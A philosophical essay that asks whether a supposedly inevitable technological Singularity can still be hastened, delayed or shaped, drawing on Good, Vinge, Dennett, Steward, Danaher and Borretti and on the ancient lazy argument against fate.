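# Can an Inevitable Singularity Be Promoted, Delayed or Shaped?

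## What the Singularity is, and why its inevitability would be a problem for decision

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines far exceed human intelligence, and after which change is too fast for humans to follow. Writers have forecast it in various forms since the 1950s. Many of them regard it as inevitable, yet many of the same people urge others to hasten, delay or steer it. It is not obvious that these attitudes are consistent, since people don't normally campaign for or against something they believe is bound to happen.

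The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. It is hard to read a doctrine of inevitability into this remark, which is a single sentence in a long memoir and mentions no date, mechanism or thinking machines. It also comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its present curiosity about science.

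The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the first such machine existed, but he called the machine itself only "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He also wanted it built, and his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

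Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the Singularity. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he describes a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He gave a fuller account ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). There he described four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered it the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only an abundance of technology that society would never properly absorb.

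The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines it more loosely, as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicted that it would come in about 2045, based on exponential trends in computing that he groups under a "law of accelerating returns".

### Three senses of one word

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "Singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post on its blog. For each school he separated a modest core claim from a strong one, a distinction that is useful for questions about inevitability.

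Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of this view holds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. People who give confident dates for its arrival usually rely on this view.

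The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong version requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. A nuclear chain reaction has the same threshold. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... adds up to ten and the process dies out. At 1.1, it keeps growing until something external, such as a physical limit, stops it. In the strong version, the process reaches superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses humans in practically every field that matters, before it meets any such limit.

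A related argument, which concerns speed alone, explains why the term is mathematical. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines start to do the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time converges on four years, at which point the calculated speed is infinite. A mathematician would call that a singularity, a point at which a function has no finite value. Real machines would hit physical limits long before then, so the remaining question is whether they could far exceed human speed in a short time.

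In the third sense, which Vinge represents, the Singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The metaphor comes from black holes. The Long Now Foundation, which credits Vinge with applying it to human affairs, quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict would both break down at the centre of a black hole. The modest version of Vinge's idea is that minds smarter than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything in our experience. The strong version is that no one can predict anything about the world after a superhuman mind arrives, because a person would have to be at least as smart as that mind to know what it would do. Vinge sometimes stated the strong version himself, as in a remark reproduced by Elon University that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

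Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, some people extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman machines and on to the year 2099. They assume that minds far better than ours will not change the pace of progress, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. They also assume that we can foresee what those minds will achieve, which contradicts the strong horizon claim. Vinge avoids these contradictions because he uses the hardware trend only to date the arrival of superhuman machines. But he still thinks that he can foresee this event and that he cannot foresee its consequences, and each of these beliefs creates a problem for anyone who wants to act.

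### The puzzle of inevitability

Singularitarianism refers to two claims, usually held together: that a Singularity is likely to come fairly soon, and that people should act deliberately to make it go well. When the term "Singularitarian" first appeared in 1991, it meant only a person who believed in the concept, but it soon came to mean an activist. In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote a set of *Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute, at first to speed up the Singularity. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence, and he shifted his effort from building powerful machines to building friendly ones.

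The two claims are compatible as long as the first is only that the Singularity is likely, because people prepare for likely things all the time. They are harder to reconcile when "likely" becomes "inevitable", as it does in Vinge's paper. He allows that the Singularity may be impossible, for instance because brains are vastly more powerful than computer scientists suppose. But "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he writes, because the competitive advantage of each step in automation is so great that a law against it would only hand the advance to somebody else. A little later he calls the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, then immediately adds, "And yet ... we are the initiators."

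Set out in steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. A person can rationally decide only about what his or her choice can affect.
2. No choice affects whether an inevitable event occurs.
3. The Singularity is inevitable.
4. So the Singularity cannot be an object of rational decision.

The first premise is close to common sense. People can decide to watch an eclipse, or to travel for a better view, but they can't decide whether one happens. The second premise follows more or less from the meaning of the word. The third is a claim about the world, and the writers who make it need to argue for it. The conclusion is broader than the premises strictly allow. They imply only that no one can decide *whether* the Singularity occurs. Concluding that there is nothing about it to decide is a further step, which people tend to take without noticing.

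If the argument succeeds, Good's plea for early construction would be as pointless as a plea for a ban or a research programme to make the machines safe.

Some of the people most committed to acting have granted a version of the principle. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the case for the Singularity Institute's work, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) say they do not know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur but would like to make its consequences good. They add that "if the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene." Their sentence is about how things turn out for humanity, not about the Singularity's arrival. A person could accept it, believe that some Singularity is bound to come, and still see a great deal to do.

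### The puzzle of unpredictability

That is also roughly Vinge's way out. He compares the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things set off, and says that we have the freedom to establish initial conditions so that events unfold in ways "less inimical than others". We cannot stop it, in other words, but we may be able to influence what sort of Singularity we get. The trouble is that this reply walks straight into the horizon:

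1. To aim at a better version of an event, a person needs some reason to think that one available act makes the better version more probable than another act does.
2. If no one can predict anything about what follows the Singularity, no one has such a reason.
3. No one can predict anything about what follows the Singularity.
4. So no one can aim at a better version of it.

The puzzle of unpredictability does not depend on the puzzle of inevitability, since an avoidable Singularity could still be unpredictable and an inevitable one might be easy to foresee. Together they are worse than either alone, because the puzzle of unpredictability rules out the most natural answer to the puzzle of inevitability.

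After comparing the Singularity to an avalanche, Vinge concedes that it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge is, and the rest of his paper supports this. He proposes that researchers put more effort into "intelligence amplification", meaning networks and interfaces that make people more capable, such as teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments or direct links between computers and nerves. He had hoped this approach would prove clearly safer than building artificial minds, but by the end he is no longer sure. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge himself worried that human minds evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He claims only that his proposals deserve consideration and may give us more options.

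Yet Vinge did not consistently hold the strong claim that premise 3 requires. He writes that our models "must be discarded" but goes on to use several in the same paper to make rough predictions. He names human extinction as one possibility, imagines minds roughly equal to ours doing menial work inside larger systems, and thinks superhuman entities will probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows.

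There is another reason to doubt that the horizon hides everything equally. The usual illustration of the strong claim is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves only someone who plays at its level could predict. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that inspecting Deep Blue would not show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. A system's goal may therefore be knowable even when its particular moves are not. But people wrote Deep Blue's code and could read it, and it matters a great deal whether a superintelligence's goal could be known in a similar way.

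### Promoting, delaying and shaping

A few terms from decision theory make both puzzles easier to handle. Suppose a traveller has a non-refundable ticket worth £100 for a nine o'clock train. She can take a bus to the station for £2 or a taxi for £15. These are her *options*. The *outcomes* she cares about are catching the train and missing it. She thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of catching it by bus and a 95 per cent chance by taxi. Each figure is the *probability* of an outcome *given an option*. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability given that option, minus the option's cost. The bus comes to 0.7 × £100 − £2 = £68 and the taxi to 0.95 × £100 − £15 = £80, so she should take the taxi.

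The train is certain to leave at nine whichever option the traveller chooses, so she has to plan around its departure but does not decide it. An event is inevitable for a person if its probability is 1 given every option the person has, and the puzzle of inevitability is the charge that the Singularity is like the nine o'clock departure. The puzzle of unpredictability is the separate charge that, even if our options lead to different outcomes, we have no probabilities like the traveller's 70 and 95 per cent for anything beyond the Singularity, and so nothing to multiply by the values of those outcomes.

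To *promote* the Singularity is to make it come sooner, as Good wished to do. To *delay* it is to make it come later. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for global regulation and restriction of technologies that might lead to it, which would at least delay it. To *shape* it is to change what kind of Singularity it is. The Singularity Institute tries to do this through its programme of "Friendly AI", machines whose benevolent motives stay stable as they improve themselves. These three actions differ from prevention, which would make the Singularity never happen. A permanent restriction would amount to prevention.

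In practice, promoting, delaying and shaping the Singularity overlap. Vinge's amplification projects would both hasten it and change its character. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn of an arms race in which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win, in which case the pace of development affects what gets built. Still, the distinctions show how much would have to be inevitable before there was nothing left to choose. If only the Singularity's occurrence is fixed, all three options remain open. A fixed date would rule out promoting and delaying it, but shaping it would be ruled out only if its character were fixed as well.

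In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we are now in the Singularity, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Meanwhile, laboratories and governments are arguing publicly about how fast AI development should go, and anyone who takes a side assumes that people can still choose at least the pace.

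## What "inevitable" can mean

The nine o'clock train was inevitable for the traveller because it would leave whichever way she went to the station. Real trains sometimes fail to run, and hardly anything has a probability of exactly 1, so a usable definition has to ask for slightly less:

> An event is *unavoidable* for agent A by time t if its probability of happening by t stays close to 1 under every option open to A.

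In symbols, P(E by t | o) ≥ 1 − ε for every option o that A has, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

This requires more than a confident forecast. A man who has taken sugar in his tea for thirty years will almost certainly take it tomorrow, but he could leave it out, so his taking sugar is predictable and also avoidable. Many forecasts of the Singularity similarly concern what people will probably do, and leave open what would happen if people did something else.

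The definition requires an agent, a time, a set of options and a description of the event, and some choices make the claim stronger than others. If an event is unavoidable by 2040, it is also unavoidable by 2100. If all the world's governments acting together could not avoid it, no single government could. If a war between two particular countries is unavoidable, so is a war of some kind. The reverse doesn't follow in any of these cases. Proving the weaker claim and then relying on the stronger one is therefore a mistake, and it is easy to make when the word "inevitable" covers both.

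Five examples help distinguish the meanings of "inevitable": one's own death, tomorrow's sunrise, the discovery of calculus, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Singularity.

### Fate and causation

At its strongest, "inevitable" means fated. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines fatalism as the thesis that all events, or at least some, are destined to occur no matter what we do. The guarantee comes from something like the will of the gods or a purpose in the universe, rather than from ordinary causes. In the familiar example, Oedipus's parents abandon him to escape a prophecy, and he fulfils it because they did. In this sense of "inevitable", the agent is everybody and the options are anything they might do.

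Fatalism is hard to believe as a view about all events. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls the idea that human choices have no influence on the future "barely coherent", and suggests that it may simply express resignation. But something close to it is often true of particular events, because of physics rather than the gods. The sun will rise tomorrow and each of us will eventually die, whatever anyone does. The development of calculus and the spread of nuclear weapons are different, because they depend on people doing mathematics and building weapons.

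The same is true of the Singularity, because people have to build the machines, or at least the machines that build the machines. If everyone gave up computing, it would not happen. So the writers who call it inevitable can't literally mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. They must be leaving out some options that they think people won't take, and they need to say which ones and why.

An event can become inevitable over time, as people run out of ways to prevent it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, Hugh Rice discusses Aristotle's example of a sea-battle. To call a battle on 1 January 2100 inevitable in 1900 is to claim that nothing, and in particular nobody, can prevent it in 1900. This claim involves two dates, the date of the battle and the date from which it is too late to stop it. Aristotle accepted that a battle already under way is necessary in this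 sense, but he denied that it had always been necessary. If Altman is right that we are already in the Singularity, nobody can now prevent it from starting, but people may have been able to prevent it ten years ago and may still be able to affect how it continues.

Causal determinism is a different idea. It is the thesis that, given how things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted it with fatalism in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with the magazine *Reason*: "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." Under determinism, human choices are among the causes, so what people do affects what happens, although earlier events have already settled what they will do.

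Determinism is also different from predictability. Hoefer points out that even if the laws fixed every detail of the future, no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to work it all out. And parts of the world could be highly predictable even if determinism were false.

Nobody knows whether determinism is true. If it is, it applies equally to all five cases and to every other event. The biologist Jerry Coyne made a similar point about human evolution in 2015 on his blog Why Evolution Is True. A determinist might think the laws of physics made human evolution inevitable from the time life began, and biologists who call evolution "contingent" aren't denying that. Likewise, people who single out the Singularity as inevitable presumably think it differs in some way from other events, and determinism doesn't explain how.

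### Avoiding things in a deterministic world

Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that something can be causally determined without being inevitable, though many people assume otherwise. In an interview that year with Taylor (2003), *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells*, he said that getting people to see that the two words "are not synonyms" felt like moving a mountain. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, so Dennett asks what avoiding is and whether it could happen in a deterministic world.

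His deterministic world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. It is a grid of cells, each of them on or off. At every step, the computer counts how many of a cell's eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. For example, if three cells in a row are on and the rest are off, the row becomes a column. The end cells have one neighbour on and go off, the middle cell has two and stays on, and the cells directly above and below the middle one have three and come on. The next step turns the column back into a row.

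Once someone has chosen the starting pattern, this rule settles everything that happens on the grid. Yet larger patterns behave in ways that invite a different description. "Gliders" are groups of five cells that travel across the screen. "Eaters" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair themselves. The enthusiasts who design these patterns think about gliders and eaters rather than single cells, since a grid of a million cells by a million has 2 to the power of a trillion possible starting patterns, far too many to search by trial and error. They want their creations to last, so they favour patterns that can block, dodge or repair damage. Dennett regards such patterns as simple avoiders, and he argues as follows:

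1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. Whatever an avoider avoids is avoidable.
3. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
4. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

One objection is that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen, which nobody ever does in a deterministic world. Dennett replies with an example in which someone throws a baseball at your head, and you see it and duck. Light from the ball was always going to reach your eyes and make you duck, so the ball was never really going to hit you, but you still avoided it. He told *Reason* that President Kennedy's assassination was not "going to happen" either, in the sense of happening regardless of what people might have done about it. If Kennedy had overslept, things would have gone differently.

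Dennett adds that foresight helps people avoid things. A person crossing a field in a thunderstorm is better off if the lightning follows a pattern she can learn, because then she can time her run. When people can do something about an event, predicting it is usually how they avoid it, so better prediction does not by itself make an event more inevitable.

### Steward's objection

Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, grants for the sake of argument Dennett's claim that a deterministic world can contain agents who avoid things. If you duck, for example, you avoid a blow to the head. But people who think that determinism makes everything inevitable mean everything that actually happens, and the blow never happened. On their view it was inevitable that you would duck, and Dennett's example gives them no reason to change their minds. Read this way, his argument shows only that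 things that never happen aren't inevitable, which nobody disputed.

She then constructs a stronger argument on his behalf. Perhaps the blow matters because it *could* have landed. In that case something else could have happened, so the ball's flying past was not inevitable. But Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future. If that is so, it is hard to see how the blow could also have been possible.

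Dennett answers that what is possible depends on which situations we compare. The philosopher J. L. Austin once missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. If determinism is true, he misses in every situation exactly like the actual one, but he holes the putt in some situations that differ slightly. Dennett thinks that ordinary talk about what people can do covers these slightly different situations too. Otherwise we would have to say that a steamship travelling at 20 knots can't travel at 25.

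Steward points out that "inevitable" must then also have a broad and a narrow sense. Determinism makes what happens inevitable in the narrow sense but not in the broad one, because slightly different conditions would have led to something else. Dennett hopes to exclude the narrow sense by appealing to the word's origin. He asks "Inevitable by whom?" and says that the universe as a whole isn't trying to avoid anything. But words can outgrow their origins. "Impossible" derives from a verb meaning "to be able", and we still use it for states of affairs in which no one is trying to do anything.

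She also doubts that the broad sense is much comfort. People who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the situation they were actually in, and Dennett tells them about slightly different situations. Fischer (2003) had a similar complaint in his review of the book. When we think of several paths as open to us, we picture them branching off from the actual past, with the laws of nature as they are. A possible benefit gives us a reason to act only if we can reach it from the situation we are actually in.

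In any case, Steward thinks Dennett has misunderstood the word "could". Looking at similar situations might show that Austin *would* have holed the putt in some of them, or that he probably would have. But to say that he *could* have holed it is to say that he had an ability in the actual world, as a good golfer on form with a short putt in light winds. Asking what he *could* have done in the similar situations doesn't help, because it raises the same question again.

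Without Dennett's account of possibility, it is a contradiction to say both that a world has only one possible future and that a blow avoided in it could have landed. Either the patterns in the Game of Life don't really avoid anything, or calling a harm "avoidable" doesn't imply that it could have happened. Steward concludes that determinism, defined this way, conflicts with a great many everyday judgements about what people could have done, so we would need a very good reason to believe it. She doesn't conclude that everything in our own world is inevitable.

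Her criticism seems right as far as determinism goes, and Dennett can't get rid of the narrow sense by appealing to a dictionary definition. Still, "inevitable by whom?" is a good question to ask about the Singularity. In the narrow sense, an agent's only option is the one he or she will in fact take, so every event that actually happens is unavoidable, including careless mistakes. If that undermines decisions, it undermines a decision about lunch as much as one about AI. A claim that the Singularity is *especially* inevitable has to be about what would happen under the different choices that particular people or institutions might make.

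### Danaher's scale

The legal philosopher John Danaher borrowed Dennett's sense of the word for just this subject, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *The Singularity* (2012). His "Inevitability Thesis" is that the creation of an *unfriendly* AI+ is inevitable, where "AI+" means any artificial intelligence greater than human and "unfriendly" means that its goals or actions are opposed to ours. He places two versions of this thesis at one end of a scale and two denials of it at the other:

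| Position | Claim |
|---|---|
| Strong inevitability | An unfriendly AI+ that can achieve its goals is bound to come. |
| Containment | An unfriendly AI+ is bound to come, but it need not have the power to achieve its goals. |
| AI husbandry | People can avoid an unfriendly AI+ and create a friendly one. |
| Strong evitability | People can avoid creating any AI+, friendly or unfriendly. |

The two inevitability positions differ over whether great intelligence brings power. People who favour containment think a machine could be highly intelligent without being powerful, for instance if it only answered questions. Danaher attributes AI husbandry to Kurzweil, and says people at the Singularity Institute would like to believe it.

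None of the four positions is simply that the Singularity is inevitable. Strong inevitability and containment both imply that superhuman machines are inevitable, since both hold that an unfriendly one is. AI husbandry leaves this open, because a person could think that some superhuman machine is unavoidable but that its motives are entirely up to us. Only strong evitability contradicts the claim that superhuman machines of some kind are inevitable. So an argument against Danaher's thesis may not show that the Singularity is avoidable, and an argument that the Singularity is inevitable may not support his thesis.

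Danaher was pessimistic. He thought that a technology "probably will be created" if it is feasible, might bring a strategic advantage, and attracts people with incentives to build it, and he wasn't sure there was any good way to avoid this. "Probably" is weaker than "inevitably". He also put the probability of creating any AI+ at about 0.75, so an unfriendly AI+ could be no more probable than that. He therefore thought an unfriendly AI+ would be hard to avoid if it turned out to be feasible, which falls short of unavoidable by the definition above.

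### "Eventually", "by 2036" and "unless"

Danaher left out the timeframe on purpose. He wrote that if the event is probable at some point and its implications are significant, it is worth thinking about now, whether it is ten years away or a thousand. That is a reasonable argument for thinking about it now, but not necessarily for building it now.

In *On Inevitability* (August 2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti accused people of overlooking this difference. He argues that "inevitable", used without a time limit, covers the whole future of humanity, and over such a long time almost anything will happen. Even human extinction is inevitable in that sense, because of thermodynamics. It may be true that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but that is not a reason to build superintelligent machines today, just as a person's eventual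 death is not a reason for them to die now.

Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "*n*-inevitable", where *n* is a number of years. Someone might claim, for example, that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, is 5-inevitable and that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. The *n* is the time in the schema, and specifying it makes the claim definite enough to dispute. Borretti thinks both example claims are false, mainly because so few companies can do the work.

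To see how much the date matters, suppose that the Singularity has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year if nobody interferes, and that a treaty could reduce this to 1 per cent.

| Within | No treaty | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| 100 years | 87% | 63% |
| 500 years | over 99.9% | 99% |

The Singularity is unavoidable over 500 years for the people who could sign the treaty, but not over a century. Signing it would double the average wait from 50 years to 100, yet a person who knew only that the Singularity was "inevitable" might well think the treaty pointless.

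Borretti concedes a little too much when he says that almost anything will happen given enough time. If the yearly chance of a Singularity started at 2 per cent and halved every year, perhaps because people lost interest or ran out of money, the total chance would never exceed 4 per cent. So even the claim that the Singularity will come eventually needs an argument that the yearly chance won't dwindle away.

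His charge also fits some people better than others. He quotes no one who argues so directly from the distant future to the present. The AI executives he describes think that superintelligence is inevitable *and coming soon*, so they already have a rough date in mind. It is fair to ask them for evidence that superintelligence will come by then whatever they do.

Claims about inevitability are also often conditional. Vinge says the Singularity will happen if it can, and most people would add that there must be no catastrophe first. Such conditions can be easy to forget. Suppose again that the Singularity has a 2 per cent chance each year, and that each year there is also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that permanently rules it out. The Singularity is certain to arrive eventually if no disaster comes. But the disaster has one chance in three of coming first, so the probability that the Singularity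 ever arrives is only two in three.

It also matters whether anyone controls the condition. If the only thing that could stop the Singularity were an asteroid that no one could deflect or summon, people would have no say over whether it happened. But if people could also stop it by deciding to, then a Singularity that is "inevitable unless we decide to stop" is avoidable.

### The kind of thing and the particular thing

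The best evidence for inevitability in the history of technology comes from inventions that several people made independently. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) mentions calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents at almost the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such inventions. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on a single inventor, although nobody can know in advance what it will be. An event can therefore be both inevitable and unpredictable.

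The sociologist Robert Merton took a similar view in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are attending to the problem. This is also conditional inevitability, since it depends partly on people working on the problem, which they might stop doing.

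These conclusions apply only to inventions described in fairly general terms. Indiana Public Media (2021) makes the usual argument that someone would have discovered calculus even if Newton had never written his ideas down, because the mathematics behind it already existed. That is plausible for a general method of handling rates of change and areas, but not for Newton's dot notation or the order of his proofs. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics of the 1922 list complained that it was imprecise about what counts as the same idea. The vaguer the description, the more pairs of inventors one can find, and the more inevitable their inventions look. Such a list also leaves out inventions that only one person ever made and those that nobody has made yet.

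Biologists face a similar problem. Coyne accepts that many Arctic mammals are white or turn white in winter because they all live in snow. But he thinks their white fur is no evidence that something like us was bound to appear, because the human brain, with its capacity for language, evolved only once.

Whether the Singularity is inevitable depends on how it is described. It might be inevitable that machines will far exceed human intelligence, but not that they will want to get rid of us. Writers have also used the word "Singularity" for both accelerating technological change and an intelligence explosion, and even if the acceleration is inevitable, the explosion may not be.

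### The five cases

The table applies the remaining meanings to each case. The entries for calculus and nuclear weapons are rough judgements, since nobody can rerun history.

| Case | Unavoidable for one person? | Unless what? | At some time? | By a given date? | Kind or particular form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's own death | Yes | Nothing we know of | Yes | By the age of 150, yes; this year, usually not | Death, yes; its day and cause, no |
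| Tomorrow's sunrise | Yes | An astronomical catastrophe | Yes | Yes, to the minute | Both |
| Discovery of calculus | Yes, even for Newton | Nobody works on the problem | Very probably | By 1700, probably, given Leibniz | The method, probably; Newton's notation, no |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes, for almost everyone | Governments hold back | To some countries, perhaps | To every country able to build them by now, no | Some spread, perhaps; to Sweden, no |
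| The Singularity | Yes, for almost everyone | It is impossible, disaster comes first, or people stop | Disputed | Disputed, and harder to show for early dates | Superhuman machines, disputed; their motives, even more so |

Of the first four cases, calculus and nuclear weapons are the useful comparisons for the Singularity, because both depended on what people chose to do. Calculus required only paper and time, so no authority in Europe could have stopped every mathematician from working on it. Nuclear weapons require large plants and a government willing to pay for them, which makes their spread easier to prevent. Borretti recalls that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, and that it would then have been quite easy to argue that the weapons' spread was inevitable. None of the three has them today, though North Korea, which is much poorer than Sweden or Switzerland,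 does.

What many people do can be practically certain for each of them, even when all of it is voluntary. Somebody will board a train in London tomorrow, and neither you nor I can prevent it, although every passenger is free to stay at home. Borretti ends by contrasting the sunrise, which is inevitable, with human action, which is not, and this contrast is too simple.

Vinge's claim about the Singularity seems to be of this kind. The agent is a single government or company, which could hold back only by letting its competitors go ahead. The event is superhuman intelligence with any motives, reached by any of his four routes. His dates are only a forecast, and his argument from competition would be no stronger or weaker if the Singularity came in 2090.

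## Whether there is any point in deciding about what will happen anyway

If Vinge is right that no single government or company can prevent the Singularity, it may seem that none of them has any reason to deliberate about it. Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the lazy argument, or the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Critics used it against the Stoics, who believed that fate, an unbroken chain of causes, determines everything that happens.

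### The sick man and the doctor

Cicero, in *On Fate*, presents the argument as advice to a sick man:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Either your recovery is fated or your failure to recover is.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

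Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, finds the same argument in *Against Celsus*, by the Christian theologian Origen, and a forerunner of it in Aristotle. The argument doesn't depend on fate. Cicero points out that replacing "it is fated" with "it has been true from all eternity" leads to the same conclusion. The third premise then requires only that "you will recover" is either true or false, which many people who reject Stoicism would accept.

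The argument goes wrong in its first two premises, where "whether or not you call a doctor" can mean two things. Suppose the man will recover because a doctor will give him the right medicine. Then it is true that he will recover, but false that he would have recovered without the doctor. Calling the doctor would be pointless only if the second claim were true. The version about eternal truth has the same fault. Cicero remarks that people who call future truths unchangeable are only explaining what their words mean. If the man is going to get better, the statement that he will is true, but its being true doesn't cause his recovery.

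Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, gave a similar reply. He divided facts into simple and complex ones. "Socrates will die on a given day" is simple, because the day is settled whatever Socrates does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because Laius can't have a son without sleeping with a woman. Likewise, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such connected events "condestinate", or co-fated, so if the sick man is fated to recover, he is also fated to call the doctor.

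By this test the Singularity is a complex fact for humanity as a whole, because somebody has to build the machines. For someone with no part in building them, such as a schoolteacher in Lisbon, it is about as simple as the date of Socrates's death, because it will happen whatever that person does.

Chrysippus's examples are a little too convenient because, as Hildebrandt notes, every wrestling match needs an opponent, whereas plenty of patients recover without a doctor. Chrysippus must therefore mean that an outcome is co-fated with whatever actually causes it, and the sick man doesn't know whether that includes a doctor. Hildebrandt reports the philosopher Tad Brennan's objection that this makes laziness rational after all, because the outcome is already settled and the man can't make his recovery any more likely by calling a doctor.

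Brennan's objection seems to confuse what is settled with what the patient knows. Suppose that 90 out of 100 patients recover if they call a doctor and 50 out of 100 if they don't, and that the doctors cause the difference (rather than, say, milder cases calling more often). What will happen to the patient may already be settled, but he doesn't know what it is. He can still use the figures to estimate his chance of recovery at 90% if he calls and 50% if he doesn't, and those two probabilities are what he needs to decide.

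A harder question is whether choices settled by fate are up to the people who make them. Chrysippus compared a person to a stone cylinder on a slope. Somebody has to push the cylinder, but it rolls because of its shape, and people likewise act on what they see because of their characters. He concluded that wicked people can't excuse themselves by blaming fate. One objection is that nobody chooses the character they start with, and philosophers still disagree about this. Like other worries about determinism, the problem isn't specific to the Singularity.

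Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle writing in about AD 200, applied the argument to deliberation. He asked what we gain by thinking about what to do if we are bound to do it anyway. Chrysippus could answer that the thinking is co-fated too. A patient who considers his symptoms and calls a doctor would not have called one if he hadn't considered them.

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody deliberates about what cannot be otherwise, such as the solstices or the incommensurability of a square's diagonal with its side. People deliberate about what is in their power. He gives the example that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, although the Scythians could presumably change theirs. This sensible principle lies behind the first premise of the puzzle of inevitability, but it doesn't support the lazy argument. A farmer who doesn't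 deliberate about the solstice still has to decide when to sow, and knowing the solstice's date helps him decide well.

### Working for an inevitable revolution

Socialists have argued about the same problem since the nineteenth century. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels called the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable", and they urged workers to unite and bring both about. The Marxist writer John Molyneux asks whether it is inconsistent to believe both in laws of history and in the importance of revolutionary activity. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler thought it was, and compared socialism to an eclipse of the moon, which nobody founds a party to bring about.

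The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov called the eclipse example supremely absurd. He replied that human action cannot be among the conditions that produce an eclipse, so only a lunatic would plan to assist one. But a revolution consists of human action. In Chrysippus's terms, the eclipse is a simple fact and the revolution is a complex one.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the same point more exactly in his book *Karl Marx's Theory of History*. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes his footnote saying that, so far as the revolution is inevitable, it is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", not in spite of what people may do. The argument is that workers will be better off under socialism, will come to see this, and, being rational, will act on it. The article discusses the objection that not everyone is equally rational, and points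 out that it also applies to the supply and demand curves in economics textbooks. That is a fair defence of Marxism as a predictive theory, but those curves only describe what large numbers of people tend to do, which is not enough to show that an outcome is inevitable.

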